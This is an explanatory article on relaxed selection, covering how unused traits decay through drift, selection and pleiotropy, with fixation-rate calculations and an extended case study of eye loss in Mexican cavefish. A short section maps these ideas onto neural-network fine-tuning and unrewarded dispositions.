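# Relaxed selection: how unused traits are lost, and whether AI training removes unrewarded dispositions in the same way

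## What relaxed selection is and what decides whether a trait is lost

Relaxed selection is the weakening or removal of a source of natural selection that used to maintain a trait. For example, good eyesight no longer helps fish survive or breed once they settle in a lightless cave, and a readiness to flee no longer helps birds on an island without predators. Evolutionary biologists study such cases to find out whether a trait persists without selection and, if not, how quickly it is lost. The results vary widely. *Relaxed selection in the wild* (Lahti, Johnson and colleagues, 2009) reviews both a population of worms whose resistance to cadmium collapsed within 9 to 18 generations of a pollution clean-up and ground squirrels near Lake Tahoe that still recognise snakes after an estimated 70,000 years without them. The same question arises about artificial neural networks, because developers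 often train a system for one purpose and then train it further for another, without knowing how much of the earlier result will remain.

A trait rarely depends on only one source of selection. Lahti and colleagues treat the net effect of selection as the sum of several sources, each with its own strength and direction. When a change in the environment weakens or removes one source, the trait's fate depends on the sum of the others. So knowing that selection has been relaxed is not enough to clearly predict what will happen to the trait, whereas knowing that a strong new source of selection has appeared usually is.

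Rayner, Sturiale and Bailey (2022), in *The persistence and evolutionary consequences of vestigial behaviours*, distinguish relaxed selection from reversed selection, in which selection acts against a trait it used to favour. Darkness can cause both in cave fish: it removes the benefit of eyes, and if eyes use energy, fish with smaller eyes leave more offspring. Insects and other arthropods that have given up sex offer a rough test of the difference. In these species, females' sexual traits are often still a disadvantage, while males' sexual traits have almost no effect on fitness because males are rare or father no offspring. Rayner and colleagues cite a comparison by van der Kooi and Schwander in which the female traits appear to have shrunk more. A trait is vestigial if it remains after the selection that maintained it has gone, whether or not it has become smaller.

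### From disuse to mutation

Charles Darwin had two explanations for the loss of useless organs. The first was that an organ shrinks when an animal does not use it, and that its offspring inherit the reduction. In the *Origin of Species* in 1859 (Darwin Online), he attributed cave animals' loss of eyes "wholly to disuse" because he found it hard to imagine that useless eyes could injure an animal living in the dark. Geneticists later rejected that kind of inheritance. His second explanation was economy. In a passage on the growth of organisms (Darwin Online), he argued that natural selection favours any reduction of a structure that has become less useful, because the individual then wastes less nourishment on it. He had in mind barnacles that live as parasites inside other barnacles, which protect them, and have more or less lost their own shells.

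Darwin knew that neither disuse nor economy could explain the last stage of a loss. In a passage that Darwin Online marks as new in the 1872 edition, he asked how an organ that has already stopped working can keep shrinking until it vanishes. Disuse can have no further effect on it, and a minute remnant of tissue takes so little food that losing it saves almost nothing. He thought the puzzle would be solved if organs tended to vary towards smaller size more than towards larger, because selection would no longer check the reductions, but he could not show that they did.

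In a letter to Darwin (*From G. J. Romanes 10 July 1874*, published by the Darwin Correspondence Project), George Romanes developed this last idea under the name "cessation of selection". Selection maintains an organ by removing the individuals with poor versions of it. Once that stops, those individuals survive and breed, and the organ's average quality falls. Romanes used domestic animals as a ready-made experiment. Farmyard birds hardly use their wings, yet their wing bones have shrunk only moderately. He estimated that cessation of selection could shrink an organ by at most 20 to 25 per cent. That left Darwin's final stage unexplained, and Romanes later supposed that the inheritance of a useless organ slowly fails by itself.

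Twentieth-century geneticists replaced this idea of failing inheritance with mutation accumulation, in which damaging mutations build up in genes that selection no longer protects. Lahti and colleagues quote the biologist Julian Huxley: "harmful mutations are not weeded out; they accumulate". The mutations spread by genetic drift, which is chance change in gene frequencies that occurs because some individuals happen to leave more offspring than others. The rival mechanism was antagonistic pleiotropy, in which one gene affects several traits and a mutation that improves one trait damages another. An unused trait can then disappear as a side effect of selection for a different trait.

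A trait's decline is not enough to show which mechanism caused it. *Changes in Intrinsic Antibiotic Susceptibility during a Long-Term Evolution Experiment* reports on 12 lineages of the bacterium *E. coli* that evolved for 50,000 generations without antibiotics. When the researchers tested evolved bacteria against 15 drugs, resistance had fallen below the ancestor's ten times as often as it had risen above it. Either neutral change or selection could produce that pattern. According to Lahti and colleagues, most biologists assumed neutral change until the 1990s. They conclude from later work that selection has contributed in most of the studies that specifically looked for it. Those studies may not be representative, because researchers tend to look for selection where they already suspect it.

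### Benefits, costs and correlated traits

Lahti and colleagues sort the influences on a trait after relaxation into benefits, costs, correlations with other traits, and neutral processes.

A trait with several uses can lose one and still be useful. Tannins protect a plant against many herbivores, so a plant that arrives in a new region without its old enemies may still need tannins against local herbivores. Sometimes the remaining use requires less of the trait. Certain plants produce seed without fertilisation but still need pollen to form the seed's food store, so selection should favour less pollen rather than none. A trait can also take on a new use, as in flightless steamer-ducks, which use their wings to paddle across the water.

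The cost of a trait can be constitutive or contingent. A constitutive cost comes from building or running the trait, so the organism bears it in any environment. Resistant mosquitoes of the genus *Culex* survive insecticide partly because they have an altered enzyme that the insecticide cannot block. The altered enzyme also works less well in the nervous system, and where nobody sprays, resistant mosquitoes are often at a disadvantage, with lower winter survival and more losses to predators. The cost is also present under spraying, but there the benefit of resistance outweighs it. A contingent cost depends on the environment, and may arise from the same change that made the trait useless. Legs became a hindrance to the ancestors of whales as they spent more time at sea. Threespine sticklebacks, small fish that carry bony plates against predators, grow more slowly while building the plates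 in fresh water but not in salt water, possibly because fresh water contains fewer of the necessary minerals.

The harm a trait does to fitness can also shrink with time, and sometimes it disappears before the trait does. While a trait lowers fitness even when unused, selection favours further mutations that reduce the harm, so an old trait may be less harmful than a new one. In a New England population of potato beetles, one of the harmful effects of insecticide resistance weakened between 1999 and 2005. Some malaria parasites may have compensated so fully for the harm of chloroquine resistance that they will stay resistant even where doctors have stopped prescribing the drug.

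If an unused trait shares its genes or its development with a useful one, selection on the useful trait protects both, an effect that Lahti and colleagues call buttressing pleiotropy. They thought it likely for behaviour, because the same nerves and hormones support many activities, but in 2009 nobody had demonstrated it directly in a natural population. *Genetically integrated traits and rugged adaptive landscapes in digital organisms* reports a clear case in self-copying computer programs that mutate and compete. The experiment began with programs that could perform a range of logic operations and then rewarded only one, called EQU. The descendants of two ancestors lost most of the unrewarded operations, but every population kept one of them, OR, and often became better at it as their EQU improved.

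A correlation between traits can also speed the loss of one of them. Laboratory fruit flies with plentiful food and water evolve to reproduce early, and the same genetic changes reduce their resistance to starvation and drought. In Mexican cavefish, greater activity of one developmental signal produces more taste buds and also causes the lens of the eye to die.

When a trait's benefits and costs are both close to zero, it can still be lost through neutral decay. Field measurements of this are scarce, and Lahti and colleagues cite two, both on sexual function in plants. In wild radish, mutations accumulated over nine generations increased the variation between plants without significantly lowering the average. In trembling aspen, which can reproduce clonally for a very long time, counts of viable pollen implied a loss of sexual fitness of between 0.0001 and 0.001 per year. Migration can speed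 up the loss of a trait. The cadmium-resistant worms lived next to populations that had never needed resistance, and immigrants from those populations probably caused much of the change, perhaps along with selection.

These influences can lead to eight outcomes, with no sharp boundaries between them. The trait can persist in three ways. It can keep its old function through some other source of selection, acquire a new function, or continue with no function at all. Persistence without a function is hard to prove because a hidden use is always possible. One candidate is the feeding apparatus of certain marine worm larvae that no longer feed and have lost the rest of their gut. In two other outcomes, the genes stay the same, but the trait weakens or disappears as each individual develops. For example, moose that grow up without wolves are less vigilant, but mothers that lose calves to returning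 wolves quickly become watchful again. In two more outcomes, evolution reduces the trait to a vestige, and in the eighth, it eliminates the trait completely.

A trait that an organism expresses only in some conditions should outlast one that it always builds, because an untriggered trait barely reduces fitness and selection cannot act on it directly. But selection also fails to remove mutations that damage the trait while it stays hidden. *Pleiotropy and the evolutionary stability of plastic phenotypes* presents a model in which selection protects a hidden trait that shares genes with one in regular use, by removing mutations that harm both. In a small population, however, drift may outweigh this selection.

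In *Study examines the evolutionary fate of 'useless' traits*, a 2009 article from NESCent, the research centre that supported the review, David Lahti said, "All traits will eventually disappear if they have no function." The review allows more room for persistence, but the two positions agree if "function" includes sharing genes with a useful trait. The remaining question is how long the loss takes. Lahti and colleagues expect a trait to decay most slowly, or not at all, where selection on a useful correlated trait maintains it, slowly where its loss is neutral, and quickly where it substantially reduces fitness. They could not test that ordering in nature because too few studies had measured the reduction in fitness.

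### How long a loss takes

In a haploid population, such as a population of bacteria, each member carries a single copy of each gene. If the population has *N* members and each has a probability *u* per generation of a mutation that destroys the trait, then *N* × *u* new loss mutations arise per generation on average. Almost all new mutations vanish within a few generations because their few carriers happen to leave no descendants, but occasionally one becomes fixed, meaning that it spreads to the entire population. The population therefore loses the trait at a rate of *N* × *u* multiplied by the chance that a given loss mutation becomes fixed.

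If losing the trait makes no difference to fitness (an individual's expected contribution to the next generation), every copy of the gene in the population has the same chance, 1/*N*, of being the ancestor of all later copies. The rate is then *Nu* × 1/*N* = *u*. Population size cancels out because a larger population produces more loss mutations, but each has a proportionately smaller chance of spreading to the whole population. With *u* at one in a million, the average wait for a loss mutation that will eventually spread this way is a million generations, or a million years for an animal that breeds annually. Drift then takes roughly 2*N* more generations to carry it through the population. The wait is shorter for a trait that depends on many genes. If a mutation in any of 50 genes could disable the trait, each at the same rate, the wait would fall to 20,000 generations.

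Now suppose that individuals without the trait have a fitness advantage *s*, because they save its cost. In the notation used here, the general formula in *From biophysics to evolutionary genetics* becomes

rate of loss = *N* × *u* × (1 − e^(−2*s*)) / (1 − e^(−2*Ns*)).

When *s* is small but *Ns* is well above 1, the bottom of the fraction is close to 1 and the top is about 2*s*, so the rate of loss is about 2*Nus*. A useful mutation with *s* = 0.01 has only about a 2 per cent chance of fixation, so it usually disappears. In a population of 100,000 with the same mutation rate as before, the rate of loss for this value of *s* is 2 × 100,000 × 0.000001 × 0.01 = 0.002 per generation, and the average wait is 500 generations.

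The mutation must still spread. *Interference of Competing Beneficial Mutations on Recombining Chromosomes* times this in the usual way, from a starting frequency of 1/*N* until the mutation is nearly universal. Under selection, the ratio of carriers to non-carriers grows by a factor of about e^*s* each generation, so rising from about 1/*N* to about *N* takes 2 ln(*N*)/*s* generations, here about 2,300. A 1 per cent fitness advantage for the mutation shortens the whole process from more than a million generations to about 2,800, most of which is spreading time.

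The table applies the formula to other values of *s*, with *N* = 100,000 and *u* = 0.000001. A negative *s* means the trait is still slightly useful, so losing it does harm.

| Advantage of losing the trait (*s*) | *N* × *s* | Rate of loss compared with neutral | Average wait for the decisive mutation (generations) |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.0001 | −10 | 0.00000004 | about 24 trillion |
| −0.00001 | −1 | 0.31 | 3.2 million |
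| 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 million |
| 0.00001 | 1 | 2.3 | 430,000 |
| 0.0001 | 10 | 20 | 50,000 |
| 0.001 | 100 | 200 | 5,000 |
| 0.01 | 1,000 | 2,000 | 500 |

A remaining benefit of one part in ten thousand, far too small to measure in the field, is enough to preserve the trait more or less indefinitely in a population of this size. An equally small disadvantage makes the loss twenty times faster. This is one reason biologists find it hard to show that a persistent trait has no function.

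Selection hardly matters in a band between these cases. If *p* is the frequency of the loss mutation, selection moves it by about *s* × *p*(1 − *p*) per generation, always in the same direction, while drift moves it at random with a variance of *p*(1 − *p*)/*N*. Drift alone takes on the order of *N* generations to fix or eliminate a common variant, and over that time the effect of selection adds up to about *Ns*. If *Ns* is much smaller than 1, meaning *s* is much smaller than 1/*N*, chance decides the outcome before selection has had any appreciable effect. *Fixation probability of rare nonmutator and evolution of mutation rates* applies the same reasoning to mutation rates, under the name of the drift-barrier hypothesis. As the remaining possible benefit shrinks, the chance of fixation falls towards the neutral value of 1/*N*.

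The threshold also largely answers Darwin's question of 1872. Suppose that an organ reduces fitness by 1 per cent at full size, and that this reduction is proportional to the organ's size. In a population of 100,000, selection shrinks the organ quickly at first, then weakens as the organ gets smaller. Once the organ is a thousandth of its original size, the reduction in fitness is 0.00001, or 1/*N*, and further shrinkage depends almost entirely on mutation and drift, at a rate close to *u*. Rayner and colleagues describe the same sequence without the numbers. This process should leave vestiges, with larger ones in smaller populations.

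In the formulas, *N* is the effective population size, which is usually smaller than a head count because individuals contribute unequally to the next generation. Some loss mutations may already be present when the environment changes, in which case there is no wait for them to arise. The formulas also treat each mutation as if it spread alone. Weissman and Barton (2012), in *Limits to the Rate of Adaptive Substitution in Sexual Populations*, calculated how much beneficial mutations in large populations interfere with one another. The effect can be drastic in asexual organisms, because beneficial mutations in different individuals cannot combine, and the spread of one eliminates the other. A loss mutation with a small benefit may therefore be eliminated by an unrelated mutation with a larger benefit, or become fixed merely because it arose in the same cell as such a mutation.

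### The corresponding terms in machine learning

A neural network turns an input into an output using a large set of adjustable numbers called weights. The loss measures the network's errors on training data, and the gradient gives the direction and size of the change to each weight that would lower the loss. Training by gradient descent repeats such small changes many times. Weight decay is a separate rule that shrinks every weight slightly at each training step, whatever the data. Fine-tuning is further training of an already trained model on new data or a new reward. In reinforcement learning, the model tries out answers or actions, and training makes the ones that earn a higher reward more likely. A disposition is a model's tendency to behave in a certain way in a certain kind of situation, such as refusing harmful requests. A disposition is "no longer selected" when nothing in the current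 training data or reward depends on it. The loss is then the same with or without the disposition, so the gradient does not correct it if it begins to weaken. New training that penalises the disposition is the counterpart of reversed selection. Weight decay acts somewhat like a constitutive cost. The counterpart of pleiotropy is that one weight usually contributes to many behaviours, so training on one behaviour can strengthen or damage another.

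## How Mexican cavefish lost their eyes

The Mexican tetra, *Astyanax mexicanus*, is a small freshwater fish with two forms. The surface form lives in rivers and has large eyes and dark pigment. The cave form lives in at least 35 caves in north-eastern Mexico and has lost its eyes and some or all of its pigment. Because the two forms can still interbreed, biologists can cross a blind fish with a sighted one, breed the offspring with each other, and identify which pieces of cavefish DNA are associated with small eyes. Surface fish from at least two separate lineages settled in caves, so researchers can also compare losses that happened independently.

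A cavefish embryo begins to develop eyes, forming a lens and an optic cup, which gives rise to the retina. Then the lens cells die. The larva's retina keeps producing cells, but so many die that it does not grow, and the eye degenerates. The adult has no visible eye.

Estimates of the age of the cave populations differ widely. Earlier estimates ran to two or three million years. Culver, Kowalko and Pipan (2023), in *Natural selection versus neutral mutation in the evolution of subterranean life*, cite a recent analysis that puts the split between cave and surface populations 161,000 to 191,000 generations ago, and another study that allows for as little as 20,000 years. Tetras in the laboratory breed at five to six months old. At that pace, the estimate in generations comes to between 67,000 and 96,000 years, or more if wild fish breed later.

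The loss has three main explanations. Under neutral decay, eyes no longer affected survival in the dark, so damaging mutations spread by drift. Under direct selection, fish with smaller eyes left more offspring, probably because eyes use energy. Under pleiotropy, selection favoured some other trait, such as a better sense of taste, and the genes that improved it also damaged the eyes.

### Neutral decay

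The German geneticist Horst Wilkens has argued for neutral decay for about 50 years. His main evidence is that eye size varies a great deal among hybrids and among fish that colonised their caves recently, as one would expect if selection had stopped removing fish with poor eyes. Culver and colleagues reply that immigration from the rivers and selection favouring both extremes of a trait also increase variation.

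Neutral decay also needs enough time. Culver and colleagues give the probability that a neutral loss mutation has become fixed at a particular gene by generation *t* as

*P* = 1 − (4*Nu* + 1) × e^(−*ut*),

where *N* is the effective population size and *u* is the rate of loss mutations per gene per generation. They take *N* to be around 200 and *u* to be about one in 100,000. The term 4*Nu* is then only 0.008, and the result depends almost entirely on *ut*. They report a probability of 0.63 for a population that split off 50,000 years ago. That figure requires 100,000 generations, or two a year. With the generation time of five years that they print, the formula gives about 0.09.

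The probability that neutral decay has disabled a given eye gene is 0.80 to 0.85 after 161,000 to 191,000 generations, and 0.32 after 20,000 years at two generations a year. If the mutation rate is ten times lower, the probability is below 0.2 even for the longest of these periods. Neutral decay may therefore have had time to disable most of the eye genes or only a few, depending on the time elapsed and the mutation rate, neither of which is known well. Culver and colleagues add that such calculations show only that neutral loss was possible.

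Another calculation starts from how much eye diameter has changed. Drift changes a trait faster in a smaller population, so for drift to account for the observed change, the effective population could have been no larger than 270 times the heritability of eye size. Heritability is the share of the variation that comes from genes, so it cannot exceed 1, and the limit is at most 270. The average estimate of the effective population in Pachón, the most studied cave, is about twice that.

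Damaged vision genes don't show whether selection or relaxed selection removed the eye. Once a fish is blind, damage to a gene that serves only vision no longer matters, so it will build up in either case. *Convergent Evolution in Amblyopsid Cavefishes* covers 88 light-related genes in the amblyopsid cavefishes of North America and their surface relatives. It looks for mutations that stop a gene from working, such as premature stop codons, which end a protein before it is complete. Surface species had lost at most 3 per cent of these genes, and blind cave species had lost significantly more. Mexican cavefish also carry many mutations in genes that probably serve vision. To tell the two explanations apart, researchers need to look at the genetic changes that first made the eye smaller.

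### The direction of the genetic changes

Protas, Conrad and colleagues (2007), in *Regressive Evolution in the Mexican Cave Tetra, Astyanax mexicanus*, looked for those changes by crossing surface fish with cavefish from Pachón. They then bred the hybrids with each other, producing 539 grandchildren, each with a random mixture of cave and surface DNA. They tracked 178 positions on the chromosomes and looked for places where fish with two cave copies differed in eye or lens size from fish with two surface copies. Geneticists call such a place a locus for the trait, and it may contain one relevant gene or several neighbouring ones.

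They found eight loci for eye size and six for lens size. Two of the lens loci coincided with eye loci, leaving 12 distinct loci. At all 12, the cave version made the eye or lens modestly smaller. They also looked for loci affecting the number of melanophores, the cells that contain dark pigment, and found 13 after merging those that coincided. The cave version reduced the number of melanophores at eight of these and increased it at five. These effects were larger than those on the eye. If the cave version were as likely to reduce the number of melanophores as to reduce eye or lens size, a difference this large would arise by chance about 4 per cent of the time.

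The direction matters because, under drift, a neutral mutation that enlarges the eye is as likely to spread as one that shrinks it. If both kinds arose equally often, the chance that all 12 mutations fixed by drift would be reductions is one in 4,096. But selection against eyes should fix reductions almost exclusively. Protas and colleagues concluded that eyes regressed mainly through selection and pigment mainly through drift or pleiotropy.

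The test's weak point is its assumption that enlarging and shrinking mutations arise equally often. Because the eye is complicated, a random mutation is more likely to damage it than to improve it. If 80 per cent of the mutations that affect eye size reduce it, the chance that drift alone would fix 12 reductions out of 12 rises to 7 per cent, and if 90 per cent do, it rises to 28 per cent. Culver and colleagues object on these grounds that the contrast between eyes and pigment may reflect the kinds of mutation that arise rather than different evolutionary processes. Researchers also chose to study eye size because cavefish have small eyes, so most of the loci were bound to show reductions.

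Pigment partly answers the objection, since mutations should damage pigment cells too. If mutations had reduced eyes only as often as the pigment loci reduced pigment, in eight cases out of 13, the chance of 12 reductions in a row would be 0.3 per cent. But pigment may be a poor comparison. *A pleiotropic interaction between vision loss and hypermelanism in Astyanax mexicanus* reports evidence from hybrids that vision loss itself increases pigment. Sighted fish adjust their colour to their background, but blind fish constantly release the hormone that stimulates pigment production. Some of the cave DNA that adds melanophores may therefore do so by impairing vision, and eye and pigment loci did coincide at four places in the 2007 map.

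New mapping has extended the evidence for this pattern beyond a single cave. *Cave evolution on repeat* (Richards, Moran and colleagues, 2026), a preprint, describes crosses between one surface female and a male from each of three caves, Pachón, Tinaja and Molino, and maps the traits of 1,328 hybrid grandchildren. Molino belongs to a different lineage from the other two. The mapping identified 16 regions of the genome associated with eye size. The preprint's table lists 31 effects of cave DNA, counting each cave separately, and 30 of them reduce the eye. The exception is the Pachón version of one region on chromosome 12. Seven of the 16 regions affect eye size in both lineages. (The text gives nine, but the table and the stated 43 per cent both correspond to seven.) The 31 effects are not independent, because Pachón and Tinaja share ancestry, and a strong mutational bias could still explain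 some of the agreement.

### What an eye costs

If selection removed the eyes, they must have done some harm, which Darwin found hard to imagine. Older arguments against selection considered the energy needed to build an eye. That amount is small, and the cavefish uses much of it anyway because its embryos start to build eyes. Protas and colleagues argued that the energy needed to maintain an eye matters more. Gram for gram, the retina uses more energy than the brain. It also uses about 50 per cent more oxygen in the dark than in the light, because its light-sensing cells have to keep up an electrical charge until light arrives. These cells also replace about a tenth of their light-sensitive discs every day.

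Moran, Softley and Warrant (2015), in *The energetic cost of vision and the evolution of eyeless Mexican cavefish*, calculated how much energy a whole fish uses for vision from measurements of eye and brain tissue, including the optic tectum, the part of the brain that processes vision. In a surface fish weighing 1 gram, vision accounts for 15 per cent of the body's resting energy use. In an 8.5-gram fish, it accounts for 5 per cent, because the eyes and brain make up a smaller share of a larger body. Young fish would therefore gain the most from losing their eyes.

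A 15 per cent saving in resting energy does not mean 15 per cent more offspring, and nobody has measured how it affects the number of offspring a fish has in a cave. But even a small increase would be enough for selection to act against eyes. In a population with an effective size of 500, roughly the average estimate for Pachón, selection starts to outweigh drift when the advantage exceeds about 1 in 500, or 0.2 per cent.

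The same group had published a different energy saving a year earlier. Moran, Softley and Warrant (2014), in *Eyeless Mexican Cavefish Save Energy by Eliminating the Circadian Rhythm in Metabolism*, measured the oxygen consumption of 31 fish that swam at a fixed speed for a week. Surface fish used more oxygen by day than by night, and kept some of this rhythm even in constant darkness. Pachón cavefish showed no clear rhythm. Cavefish in the dark used 27 per cent less energy than surface fish kept under a normal cycle of day and night. When both forms were in constant darkness, cavefish used 38 per cent less, with a 5-gram cavefish using 323 joules a day and a surface fish of the same weight using 525. In the abstract, this appears as surface fish using 38 per cent more. These figures cover the whole animal and its daily rhythm, so they do not show how much energy a fish saves by having no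 eyes.

The energy argument also assumes that food is scarce. Charles Breder, who observed the fish in their caves in the mid-twentieth century, doubted this, at least for the Chica cave, where a large bat colony supplies droppings and surface fish that get in are as well fed as the cavefish. Food is scarce in the Río Subterráneo cave. On several visits there, Espinasa, Bibliowicz and colleagues (2014, *Enhanced prey capture skills in Astyanax cavefish larvae*) observed that surface fish washed in by floods were thin and often dying, while cavefish in the same pool were well nourished. Culver and colleagues note that few studies have measured the food supply directly and that conditions today may differ from those when the fish arrived. They also suggest that darkness makes food effectively scarce even where it is plentiful, because a fish that relies on sight cannot find it. That would explain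 why surface fish go hungry, but it does less to explain why a well-fed cavefish would benefit from losing its eyes.

### Eyes as a side effect

*Sonic hedgehog*, or *shh*, is a gene whose protein directs the development of structures along the midline of the embryo, including the jaws, teeth and taste buds. The gene is active over a wider area in cavefish embryos than in surface fish embryos. Researchers suppressed eye development on one side of surface fish embryos by increasing the gene's activity on that side. In cavefish, this wider activity causes the lens to die, though Espinasa and colleagues wrote in 2014 that the steps involved were still unknown.

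The lens in turn controls much of the rest of the eye. When researchers transplanted a lens from a surface embryo into a cavefish embryo, the cavefish grew a large eye. The reverse transplant gave the surface fish a degenerate eye.

The same signal, *shh*, also produces more taste buds and larger jaws. Culver and colleagues consider the most direct observation of this to be an experiment on a surface fish that carried a heat-sensitive copy of *shh*. Either its eyes degenerated or its taste buds increased, depending on the temperature. They add that nobody has shown that the natural level of *shh* in cavefish is high enough to produce these differences. The pleiotropic explanation also requires that selection favoured the extra *shh* activity because it improved feeding, and strongly enough to account for the loss of the eye.

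The 2007 map offers a partial test of the trade-off with feeding. Six of the 12 eye and lens loci coincided with loci for jaw size, teeth or taste buds. The other six accounted for more of the inherited variation in eye size (23 per cent against 9) and in one of the two lens measurements (36 per cent against 7). For the other lens measurement, each group accounted for less than 2 per cent. Eye size was also at most weakly correlated with the feeding traits in the hybrids. Protas and colleagues concluded that the trade-off could not be the only cause of eye loss.

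Pleiotropy could also link eye loss to behaviour. Many cavefish swim towards a vibrating object, which helps them find prey in the dark. They sense the vibration with small skin organs called neuromasts, and blind fish have some of these in the empty eye socket. In hybrids, the loci affecting this behaviour, the socket neuromasts and eye size are clustered in two parts of the genome. The researchers who found the clusters proposed that selection for the behaviour contributed to eye loss.

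Richard Borowsky, one of the researchers on the 2007 map, rejected this explanation in 2013, in *Eye regression in blind Astyanax cavefish*. He argued that the peaks for behaviour and eye size in one of the two clusters are too far apart to come from the same gene. He also argued that neuromasts in an empty socket could not have driven the loss of the eye, because they did not exist until the eye had gone, and that if the eye had shrunk only as a side effect, some loci should have enlarged it. The published response, *Evolution of an adaptive behavior and its sensory receptors promotes eye regression*, points out that some surface fish with full eyes already show a weak form of the behaviour, and that these fish get more food than others in the dark but not in the light. It also quotes a warning from Orr, the geneticist who devised the test of direction, that the test cannot fully exclude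 the possibility that a trait "changed as a correlated response to selection". The response is right about the test, because if more *shh* activity always means a better mouth and a worse eye, selection for feeding would also shrink the eye at every locus involved. But this would apply only to loci that affect both traits, which in the 2007 map were half the total and had the smaller share of the effect.

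Espinasa and colleagues tested whether the absence of an eye is enough to improve feeding. Without an eye, the bones of the face develop differently and the nostril pits become about 13 per cent wider, which might sharpen smell. They first put pairs of cavefish and surface fish larvae in the dark with live prey for two minutes. The cavefish ate more in nine of 17 matches, the surface fish in three, and the rest were ties. They then removed the lenses from surface fish embryos, which made the eyes degenerate, and paired these larvae with intact siblings. In 14 matches, the blinded fish won four and lost five. The cavefish's feeding advantage therefore seems to come from something other than the missing eye, although 14 matches are too few to detect a small benefit.

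Two studies from 2026 reach different conclusions about how closely the cave traits are connected. Richards and colleagues found little overlap, with only one of their 16 eye regions coinciding with a region for sleep and none with regions for the amount eaten or for early fat storage. They did not map taste buds or jaws, so their results do not settle the case of *shh*. Choy, Enriquez and colleagues measured nine traits in hybrids from the same three caves and found many correlations, most of them weak or moderate (*Analysis of multi-trait evolution across independently evolved cavefish populations*, 2026). In all three groups, hybrids with smaller eyes also spent less time near the bottom of an unfamiliar tank, a cavefish-like response to stress.

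A correlation in hybrids can mean that one gene affects both traits, or that two genes lie close together on a chromosome and the fish inherit them together. Choy and colleagues tested these possibilities for *oca2*, a gene that causes albinism when damaged. Albino hybrids had smaller eyes than their pigmented siblings. The team then compared 21 surface fish in which both copies of *oca2* were disabled with 10 normal siblings. The albinos spent less time near the bottom, but their eyes were no smaller. So *oca2* appears to affect the stress response directly, while the hybrids' smaller eyes probably come from a neighbouring gene. Choy and colleagues do not rule out that *oca2* affects eye size in combination with other cave mutations.

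### Selection against immigrants

Floods wash surface fish into many of the caves, and these fish bring working eye genes with them. Any explanation of blindness has to account for how the cave populations lost their eyes despite this. Culver and colleagues set out a model with three steps per generation. Let *q* be the frequency in the cave of a version of a gene that causes blindness, and *Q* its frequency in the rivers. Selection first changes *q* to

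*q*₁ = [(1 + *s*)*q*² + (1 + *hs*)*q*(1 − *q*)] / [(1 + *s*)*q*² + 2(1 + *hs*)*q*(1 − *q*) + (1 − *q*)²],

where *s* is the advantage of a fish with two copies of the blindness version, and *h* is the fraction of that advantage that a fish with one copy has. Then surface fish replace a fraction *m* of the population, and the frequency becomes *q*₂ = *q*₁(1 − *m*) + *Qm*. Finally, mutation turns a fraction *u* of the remaining working copies into blindness copies, which gives *q*₂ + (1 − *q*₂)*u*.

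Without selection, *s* is zero, and the frequency of the blindness version settles at about (*mQ* + *u*)/(*m* + *u*). Suppose one fish in a thousand is an immigrant, one gene copy in a million mutates per generation, and 1 per cent of copies in the river are already the blindness version. The frequency in the cave then stays at about 1.1 per cent however long the population lives in the dark, because immigrants bring in working copies a thousand times faster than mutation disables them. Neutral decay can make the blindness version predominate only if immigration is rarer than mutation, which would require a cave almost completely cut off from the surface.

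Selection can keep the blindness versions of genes common despite immigration, but it must be fairly strong. To simplify the 2007 map, suppose that 12 loci contribute equally and that a fish with all 24 blindness copies has a total advantage of *s*, so that each copy contributes *s*/24. When half the copies in the cave are of the blindness version, selection raises their frequency by ¼ × *s*/24 per generation. If a fraction *m* of the fish are immigrants each generation, immigration lowers it by about *m*/2. The two effects balance when *s* = 48*m*, and below that value the blindness versions stay in the minority. With one immigrant in a thousand, blindness must therefore have an advantage of nearly 5 per cent for its versions to make up half the copies.

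| Immigrants per generation | Advantage of blindness needed to make the cave versions the majority |
|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.5 per cent |
| 1 in 1,000 | 4.8 per cent |
| 1 in 100 | 48 per cent |

Estimates of immigration into Mexican caves cover this whole range, so the model does not give a single answer. Culver and colleagues cite a separate analysis, based on whole genomes, in which an advantage of about 1 per cent was enough to drive blindness mutations towards fixation, and they consider such values feasible. A single gene with a large effect would need less selection than 12 small ones. If one copy of the blindness version gives half the benefit of two, then by the same calculation its advantage must be about four times the rate of immigration, instead of 48 times. A recessive version, which has no effect in a single copy, needs a larger advantage because hardly any fish have two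 copies while it is rare. If it starts at a frequency of 1 per cent, it needs an advantage of about 25 times the rate of immigration to spread, about half of what the 12 small genes require.

An advantage of several per cent might be visible in a tank. In an earlier experiment, Sadoglu had raised 208 hybrid grandchildren in darkness and as many in light, with abundant food. A third of the fish died within three months, and the survivors' eyes were the same size in both groups. Espinasa and colleagues repeated the experiment with very little food, giving each group of 200 larvae about five tiny shrimp per fish every third day. By day 17, 85 per cent of the larvae had died. The survivors' eyes averaged 0.230 millimetres in the dark and 0.219 in the light. The difference was not significant, and if small eyes help in the dark, the fish raised there should have had the smaller eyes. The experiment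 did not measure how much prey each hybrid caught, so it cannot show directly whether small eyes help a fish to feed.

Espinasa and colleagues warned against overvaluing this result, and a calculation supports their caution. In the model with 12 equal loci, hybrid grandchildren have an average of 12 cave copies out of 24, with a standard deviation of about 2.4. If a full set of cave copies gave a 5 per cent advantage, one round of selection would raise the survivors' average by about 0.01 of a copy, or a two-hundredth of a standard deviation. Two groups of 30 survivors will typically differ by a quarter of a standard deviation by chance. Even an advantage ten times as large would be too small to detect. The experiments are therefore evidence against a very strong effect of eye size on the survival of larvae, but they provide almost no evidence about selection of the strength that the model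 requires.

Selection could also act through fish leaving the cave, which tank experiments would not show. About a century ago, the zoologist Ray Lankester suggested that fish with eyes swim towards the light and leave, while blind fish stay. Each departure would remove working eye genes from the cave population, just as a death would. This would work even if food were plentiful and eyes used little energy, and it could add to any advantage from saving energy.

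### Both drift and selection

Culver and colleagues call the choice between selection and neutral mutation a false dichotomy. Most studies tested for only one process and found that it was happening or at least possible. Studies of pleiotropy ignored neutral mutation, and supporters of neutral mutation paid little attention to the traits that cavefish had gained. Mutations with no effect on fitness inevitably accumulate, and selection inevitably acts wherever versions of a gene differ in fitness. Culver and colleagues think both most likely contributed significantly to the loss of eyes and pigment, but how much each contributed and when is still an open question.

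The eye may have been lost in two stages, as could any useless organ that reduces fitness less as it shrinks. Selection would shrink the eye until its remaining effect on fitness fell to the threshold where drift takes over. If a full-sized eye reduces fitness by 5 per cent and the effective population is 500, the eye would reach that threshold at about a twenty-fifth of its original size. Drift and mutation would then govern the rest of the loss, including the decay of genes that serve only vision. On this account, selection produced the uniform direction of the eye loci, and drift and mutation later damaged the vision genes.

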